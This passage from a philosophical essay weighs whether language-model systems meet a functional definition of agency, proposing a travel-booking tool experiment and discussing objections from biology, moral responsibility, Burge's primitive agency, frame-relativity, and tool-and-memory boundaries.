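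Schulz and Scheuber are most concerned about the influence of training text. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower after reading a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person's score would change after reading the same texts, and the models correctly predicted the direction and size of the changes. GPT-4 might therefore have been continuing the text as people usually would, without being in any state resembling anxiety. Likewise, a language model could stop pursuing a worthless outcome because people do so in the stories it was trained on.

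This confound is less damaging for a functional definition than for a claim about human psychology. If a model reliably chooses actions for their results, it doesn't matter that it learned to do so from text. But the tester still has to show that the model is using information about the particular actions available to it. A good way to do this is to give the model arbitrary tools with meaningless names, because it can't have learned what they do from its training text.

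### One experiment for all three conditions

An experimenter can test all three conditions in one tool-using agent by changing both an action's effect and the value of its outcome. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) treats both changes as tests of goal-directed behaviour. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a suitable sequence of learning, change and test.

Suppose a language model with fixed weights helps travellers and can use one of two tools in each round. Tool K reserves a seat, which is worth 3 points, and tool M orders a meal, which is worth 2. The model isn't told what the tools do and has 20 rounds to find out. The experimenter then copies the model together with its conversation so far and divides the copies into four groups.

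| Group | Tool K gives | Tool M gives | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Seat, worth 3 | Meal, worth 2 | K |
| Seats lose their value | Seat, worth 0 | Meal, worth 2 | M |
| Tools swap effects | Meal, worth 2 | Seat, worth 3 | M |
| Both changes | Meal, worth 2 | Seat, worth 0 | K |

In the last group, the two changes cancel out, so the right choice is to keep the same tool. This group detects a system that switches tools whenever it is told of a change. A system that never switches would be right in this group but wrong in the middle two.

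In the first part of the test, the experimenter announces the changes and hides the results of every tool call. She announces the loss of value by saying that the railway has stopped checking reservations, without mentioning either tool. The system's first choice after the announcement then depends on what it already represents.

| System | Seats lose value | Tools swap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
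| Fixed rule: always use K | K | K | K |
| Stored value for each tool | K | K | K |
| Stored outcomes that change only with experience | M | K | M |
| Outcome model that can take in news about the tools | M | M | K |
| Switches at any news | M | M | M |

Like the program with a successor representation, the system in the third row can apply the news about seats at once but has to use the tools again before it learns about the swap. It still has an outcome model, so the second column matters most for the outcome-modelling condition. The other two columns show how flexibly the system can revise its model.

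For the second part, the experimenter takes new copies of the system, swaps the tools without announcing it and shows the result of every call. This tests adaptation separately from outcome modelling, because a system that stores only the value of each tool can still eventually switch to M if it sometimes tries both.

She should write down the predictions before running anything:

| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
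|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Before any change, the model mostly chooses K, even if she lists the tools in a different order | It chooses at random or always picks the first tool listed |
| Outcome model | When it hears that seats are worthless, its next choice is M | It keeps choosing K until it sees bad results |
| Adaptation | After the unannounced swap, it moves to M as results come in | It keeps choosing K although K now delivers meals |

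Half the runs should use K for meals and M for seats, in case the model is biased towards one of the letters. Each group also needs enough copies, because a language model's choices are partly random. With 20 copies, choosing between the tools at random would produce at least 15 correct answers only about 2% of the time.

To investigate a failure, the experimenter can ask some spare copies which tool reserves a seat and what a seat is worth. If they answer correctly while the others keep choosing K, the model has the information but isn't using it. If they answer wrongly, the model may not have learned in the first 20 rounds what the tools do, and the experiment should start again with a longer learning phase. She should use spare copies because the question could lead a model to consider outcomes it would otherwise ignore.

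The results could also show that a model meets one condition but not another. A model that switches when seats lose their value but doesn't adjust to the unannounced swap would resemble the route planner with an old map. One that keeps choosing K after the news about seats, but eventually chooses M after the swap, would resemble the homeostat.

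## Objections: too weak, too strong, and dependent on the observer

If a language model passed every part of the experiment with the two travel tools, some critics would still deny that it is an agent, because it has nothing to lose if a booking fails or because it can't be held responsible for what it does. Others would object that the same test excludes a bacterium swimming toward food, even though it seems to be doing something. Still others would say that the result depends on what the experimenter counted as "the model".

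### Norms that come from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must act according to norms of its own. Against the language model, their argument would run as follows:

1. An agent acts according to norms, so its actions can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.
2. These norms must belong to the agent. It isn't enough that a designer or observer judges the results by her own standards.
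3. A system has norms of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
4. A language model's existence doesn't depend on what it does.
5. So a language model isn't an agent.

The third premise comes from biology. A cell is a network of chemical processes that keep each other going, and any of them would run down outside the network. The cell must keep taking in energy and repairing its membrane, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. Related accounts make the same connection. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) defines agency partly as an organism's autonomous activity to maintain its life functions. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025) describes cells as evaluating features of their surroundings as good or bad for themselves. By contrast, a language model's weights stay on a disk whether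 or not it books the right ticket, and other people supply the electricity it runs on.

Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow that brain patterns or social habits could form a self-sustaining network of the right kind. The fourth premise is therefore about how engineers currently build AI systems, and it could become false.

They also argue that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, because otherwise an observer has to draw the boundary. That observer would then need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end. But the regress stops at the first observer who marks herself off, as a living person does, so the argument shows at most that some agents must define their own boundaries.

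Fulda attacks the third premise. An animal can try and fail to eat an insect yet survive, and a body can malfunction for years without ceasing to exist. If norms came only from the conditions of existence, it would be hard to see why these count as failures. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the threat may be indirect, since an animal that keeps missing insects will eventually starve. A hunger striker is a harder case, because her goal makes her less likely to survive. They might say that she is maintaining her identity as a campaigner. But if that kind of identity counts, it becomes harder to exclude an AI product whose maker will withdraw it if it keeps booking the wrong tickets.

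The best reply to the whole argument is that the functional definition was never meant to settle whether outcomes are good or bad for the system itself. Two copies of the ticket-booking model could differ only in who pays for their servers. The owner pays for the first copy's, while the second has to pay for its own out of booking fees and will be deleted if the money runs out. The second copy's existence therefore depends on what it does, a little like a cell's. But if the railway's website goes down, both copies will look for another seller, and anyone who wants to stop them has to block the same routes. Miehling and colleagues mention normativity in Barandiaran's sense as a stronger condition that functional agency doesn't include. The two sides can therefore agree about everything the model can do, while the functional definition leaves open whether a failed booking is bad for the model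 itself, which would matter to someone concerned about its welfare.

### Do goals have to come from inside?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, partly because people set the systems' objectives in advance. They say that a bacterium, by contrast, pursues its own goal of survival.

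One reply is that human goals have outside origins too. Evolution made us like sugar, and parents, schools and advertisers gave us many of our other goals. Formosa and colleagues' own comparison supports this reply. They liken AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. Some theories of autonomy hold that a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband isn't fully autonomous, even if she endorses obedience on reflection. Yet she is clearly an agent, since she plans meals, catches trains and finds another route when a road is closed. The origin of her goals seems to affect how autonomous she is, but not whether she is an agent.

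This reply is less effective against Barandiaran and colleagues, who don't object to outside origins as such. They accept that social norms can begin outside a person if she internalises them and if success or failure has some effect on her. Hunger came from evolution, but it concerns whether the individual animal survives. To answer them, a defender has to rely on the limited purpose of the functional definition.

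Formosa and colleagues also say that language models don't adapt to new contexts. This is hard to accept because, in an experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a model did much better when its context included past attempts, even though its weights stayed the same.

### Reasons and commitments

Joseph Keshet starts from a much more demanding example than a bacterium: a person who makes a promise and can answer for breaking it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues about systems built on the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models:

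1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Taking on commitments requires "intrinsic intentionality" and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both of the abilities in the second premise.
5. So they are not morally responsible for their outputs.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet illustrates commitment by comparing a liar with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the liar because the lie, unlike the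 seizure, expresses a commitment to a course of action.

Keshet defends the fourth premise largely by appeal to how the models work. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. He argues that this randomness doesn't amount to choice. When a model generates several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent answer, he sees only more statistical selection. In one conversation a model might generate the claim that people should keep their promises, and in another a defence of breaking a promise, without being able to reconcile the two.

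Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but it isn't evidence against choice either. An engineer can set a model to always take the most probable token, and that change alone gives no reason to think the model would start failing the test with the travel tools. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own attempts and receives rewards for the successful ones.

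A deeper difficulty is that Keshet takes no position on what makes intentionality intrinsic, and allows that it may be physical. If it is, describing a model as a mapping from inputs to probabilities can't show that it lacks intrinsic intentionality, just as describing neurons can't show that people lack beliefs. Keshet also takes an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that a system trained only on text defines its symbols by other symbols, so nothing ties them to the world. This is a serious worry about a model that only writes, but it is less clear how far it applies to one that presses a button to get a ticket and then finds out whether it got one.

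Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, it doesn't refute the functional definition, because its conclusion is about moral responsibility. A system that can't take on commitments could still work out which tool reserves a seat. Keshet accepts that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires can help people predict it, and denies only that this gives it real commitments. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) distinguishes what agency consists in from when it is rational to attribute agency to a system. Someone deciding how to keep a model away from a file mainly needs to answer the second question.

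Using the word "agent" for this purpose is still risky, since people may assume that an agent can take the blame. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the designers, companies, users and institutions involved. Supporters of the functional definition can agree, and they would do well to say so. If a model buys a ticket for the wrong day, calling it an agent doesn't excuse the company that sold the model.

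### Does an agent have to be conscious?

Some critics think that an action must have a subject, and that only a conscious system can be one. Keshet comes close to this view when he points out that there is no evidence that language models have a first-person perspective.

Formosa and colleagues argue that basic agency doesn't require consciousness, though they deny that current AI systems have basic agency. In their view, a bacterium can pursue a goal without awareness. They report a traditional view that moral agency does require consciousness, because it involves deliberating rationally and knowing what morality demands. But they don't rule out that a future system could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

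The research on rats gives another reason to separate the question of agency from the question of consciousness. Experimenters could tell whether a rat was pressing a lever for the food or out of habit without first settling whether rats are conscious. If agency required consciousness by definition, they would have learned just as much about the rat's abilities but could not have called it an agent until they knew whether it was conscious.

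### Burge and the paramecium

The American philosopher Tyler Burge worries about the opposite mistake, which he calls hyper-intellectualisation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* entry, he thinks that theories of action tend to base their requirements for animals on the intentional actions of adult humans who use language. His book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) describes a "primitive agency" that probably extends to single-celled organisms. This suggests an argument against the outcome model condition:

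1. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, acts when it swims or eats.
2. It doesn't represent what its swimming or eating will bring about.
3. So a system can act without representing the outcomes of its actions.

Burge's reason for the second premise is his sharp distinction between sensitivity and representation. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as accepting that anatomy shows a continuum between an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human vision. But he thinks explanations of vision in mammals and other relatively complex animals treat perceptual representation as "a distinctive kind of psychological state".

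Burge supports the first premise mainly with examples. A paramecium's eating is an action because the whole organism turns to bring its gullet toward the food. Moving proteins through its membrane isn't, because this doesn't involve coordinated behaviour by the whole cell. Coughing and shivering involve the whole body, but he usually excludes them too, because they don't come from the animal's "central behavioral capacities", which in larger animals correspond roughly to control by the central nervous system.

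It is much less clear what they would be in a cell. The nucleus is the obvious candidate, but it regulates almost everything the cell does, including the processes that Burge wants to exclude. This doesn't refute him, because he offers his description as a guide and not a definition. But it does mean that the description will do little to persuade someone who doubts that swimming is an action.

Still, many people would share Burge's judgement, and simple organisms can do more than respond to one signal at a time. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* use information about several features of the water to find a position that balances their competing needs.

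One reply is that agency comes in degrees, so a paramecium has a little of it. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's range of concepts of agency, the most minimal of which requires only that the force behind an action come from inside the agent. But Miehling and colleagues can't simply adopt this reply, because their scales measure how much agency a system has once it meets all three conditions, and the paramecium has no outcome model. If they dropped that requirement, they would also have to admit other systems without outcome models, such as the homeostat, and if they dropped adaptation as well, they would have to admit the thermostat.

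They could instead say that the paramecium acts but doesn't have functional agency. This sounds odd, but they already say that the thermostat generates actions without having functional agency. This answer also preserves a useful distinction between the paramecium and a rat that presses a lever less once it no longer wants the food. To predict what the rat will do, we need to know what it has learned about the food as well as what it can sense now.

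People also act out of habit. A driver may signal before turning into her own street without thinking of the cars behind her. The reply, as with the rat that presses a lever from habit, is to judge her by what she can do over time. This reply doesn't help with the paramecium, which never has an outcome model.

*Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) helps explain why these objections conflict. It describes an "architectural approach", in which researchers choose some systems as model examples of agents, study how they work and extrapolate from them. Burge includes paramecia among his examples, so he finds the outcome model condition too strong. Keshet starts with people who can justify or repudiate what they have done, and so would find all three conditions too weak. Learning more about paramecia won't settle which examples to start from. For predicting AI systems, it makes more sense to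 group them by how they respond when the effects or the value of their actions change.

### Two frames, opposite verdicts

Abel and colleagues challenge an assumption behind all these disputes, that a system either meets the conditions or doesn't, whoever is looking. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that the observer has to make first. Drawing on Barandiaran's list, they identify four:

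| Property | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of her surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | One set of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none |
| Goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the "goal" of doing so |
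| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs |

The problem with goals has a simple mathematical form. If the reward is zero whatever a system does, then

$$V_\pi(s_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

and every policy is as good as the best one. Any behaviour at all is therefore consistent with perfect pursuit of this empty goal. To rule it out, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether mentioning a goal helps to predict the system.

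Abel and colleagues point out that the same policy can count as adaptive or fixed, which is also a problem for Miehling and colleagues' definition. Suppose a robot comes to a junction where one of two roads is open. A light is green when the left road is open and red when the right one is. The robot turns left on green and right on red.

One observer describes the situation as "being at the junction". When the open road changes, turning left leads to a dead end instead of the destination. The robot then turns right, so it has adapted to a change in what its action does.

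Another observer describes the situation as "being at the junction with a green light" or "being at the junction with a red light". Turning left has always led to the destination on green and to a dead end on red. The effects of the robot's actions haven't changed, and neither has its rule. If someone rewired the light so that green meant the right-hand road was open, turning left on green would lead to a dead end, but the robot would keep doing it, so in this frame it doesn't adapt.

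Both observers describe the robot correctly. Replacing "adaptation" with "responding to changed effects" doesn't remove their disagreement, because they disagree about what counts as a changed effect and what counts as a new situation.

### Arbitrary, or relative like velocity?

The word "frame" suggests a comparison with physics. If a passenger walks at 5 km/h toward the front of a train that is travelling at 100 km/h, her speed relative to the track is

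$$v_{\text{track}} = v_{\text{train}} + v_{\text{walk}} = 100 + 5 = 105 \text{ km/h}$$

Her speed is defined only relative to a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Anyone who measures it correctly will get 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track.

Agency seems to be relative in much the same way. Once an observer has said what counts as the robot's situation, whether the robot adapts is a factual question that she can answer by rewiring the light. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but that doesn't imply that the verdict within a frame is arbitrary.

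But the comparison is imperfect, because physics has a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They acknowledge that they haven't defined frames mathematically or formally proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose between frames. The robot example can be worked out by hand, but a large AI system may be harder to analyse.

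The choice of frame is also easier for agency than for velocity, because a particular question about a system will often favour one frame, whereas neither the train nor the track is the right frame for every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the robot can get through the junction today can include the light in the situation. If she is worried that vandals will rewire the light, she should choose a frame in which its meaning can change. She should also fix the frame before testing and use it for every system she compares. Otherwise, she could count a language model's different answers to different questions as adaptation while denying that the robot adapts.

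Biological accounts of agency also face the problem that the verdict can depend on where an observer draws the system's boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that when a cat warms her kitten, only the mother is acting. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, discusses Fred Cummins's objection that if we treat the two cats as one system, the source of the movement is inside it and all of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions seem to hold. They could reply that the parts of a single system must keep each other going, and that although the kitten needs its mother's warmth, she could survive without the kitten. This gives a reason to treat the cats as two systems, but someone still has to decide how much mutual dependence is enough to make them one.

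### A bare model, and a model with tools and memory

The choice of boundary has practical consequences for language models. Suppose a ticket-booking model discovers that a button only saves drafts, and records this in a notes file. Its user later starts a new conversation and asks for another ticket.

| What counts as the system | What it does | Effect of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Turn text into probabilities for the next token | None: the same input still gives the same probabilities |
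| The model and its current conversation | Writes text and requests tool calls | It avoids the button until the conversation ends |
| The model with its tools and notes | Searches, pays and keeps records | It can avoid the button in later conversations too |

The weights alone are like the robot with a fixed rule. The model with its notes adapts for much longer, although the weights are the same. An experimenter can check the source of this adaptation by deleting the notes file. If the model goes back to pressing the button, its success in the new conversation depended on both the model and the notes.

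Miehling and colleagues say that tools have no agency because a model has to call them explicitly. This is plausible for a single tool, such as a payment service, but it doesn't follow that tools make no difference to the agency of the whole system. Without the payment service, the model can only describe how to buy a ticket.

We still need a way to decide what counts as part of the agent. Tomczyk takes up the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that a person and a device can form a single cognitive system if each continuously influences the other. A file of notes passes this test because the model writes it and then acts on its contents, but a printed timetable doesn't because the model can read it but not change it. However, the railway's website also responds to the model and influences what it does next, so mutual influence alone would make the website part of the agent.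 For safety, a better boundary would include whatever the model can still use after someone has tried to stop it. If an engineer blocks one website but leaves the notes and other tools in place, she should test the model with them.

Tomczyk concludes that a person and a device together can meet Barandiaran's conditions, even though the combination isn't alive. The living person supplies the values and starts the activity, and the processes that carry it out extend across both person and device. On this view, a traveller working closely with a language model could be part of a larger agent. It wouldn't follow that a model with tools is an agent by itself, and Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment.

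### Can a group have more agency than its members?

The boundary can also enclose several models that work together. Miehling and colleagues claim that memory, tools and interaction can produce "a collective agency beyond that of the individual components". This matters for safety because, if true, testing each model separately could miss what the group can do.

A system can have functional agency even if none of its parts does. For example, one program might learn from experience what each travel tool does but never use the tools, while another always uses whichever tool the first program rates highest. The first has an outcome model but doesn't act, and the second acts but has no outcome model and never changes its rule. Together they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt, so the pair has functional agency.

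Miehling and colleagues propose, more ambitiously, that groups of fairly simple agents could develop causal reasoning and awareness of their own errors. They support this mainly with research on other systems. Babies learn by handling objects and combining what they see with what they feel. Some neuroscientists think that the brain learns causes by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. People can judge their own confidence better by comparing it with other people's. Miehling and colleagues suggest that AI agents could benefit in similar ways from using tools, testing predictions and telling each other how uncertain they are.

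These analogies are reasons to investigate, but Miehling and colleagues report no experiment that compares a group's functional agency with that of its members. They present the mechanisms as viable paths and say that the new capabilities would not appear automatically.

Their most concrete example doesn't establish the claim either. In it, a pair of agents gains some autonomy over goals because one sets a subgoal for the other. But functional agency covers only autonomy over means, and none of its three scales measures the ability to set goals. The example may instead show that the pair has more of some other kind of agency.

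Interaction can also fail to help. Suppose three models vote on which travel tool to use after an unannounced swap, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784$$

If the members are copies that always make the same mistakes, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. If each member is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, voting lowers the group's accuracy to about 35%.

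An experimenter could test the claim properly by running the experiment with the travel tools on both the group and its best member. She should give both the same tools, information and total amount of computing, since a group might otherwise do better just because it has more chances to find the answer. She could then run the group again with the messages between its members blocked. If it adapts just as well, its advantage doesn't come from the interaction.
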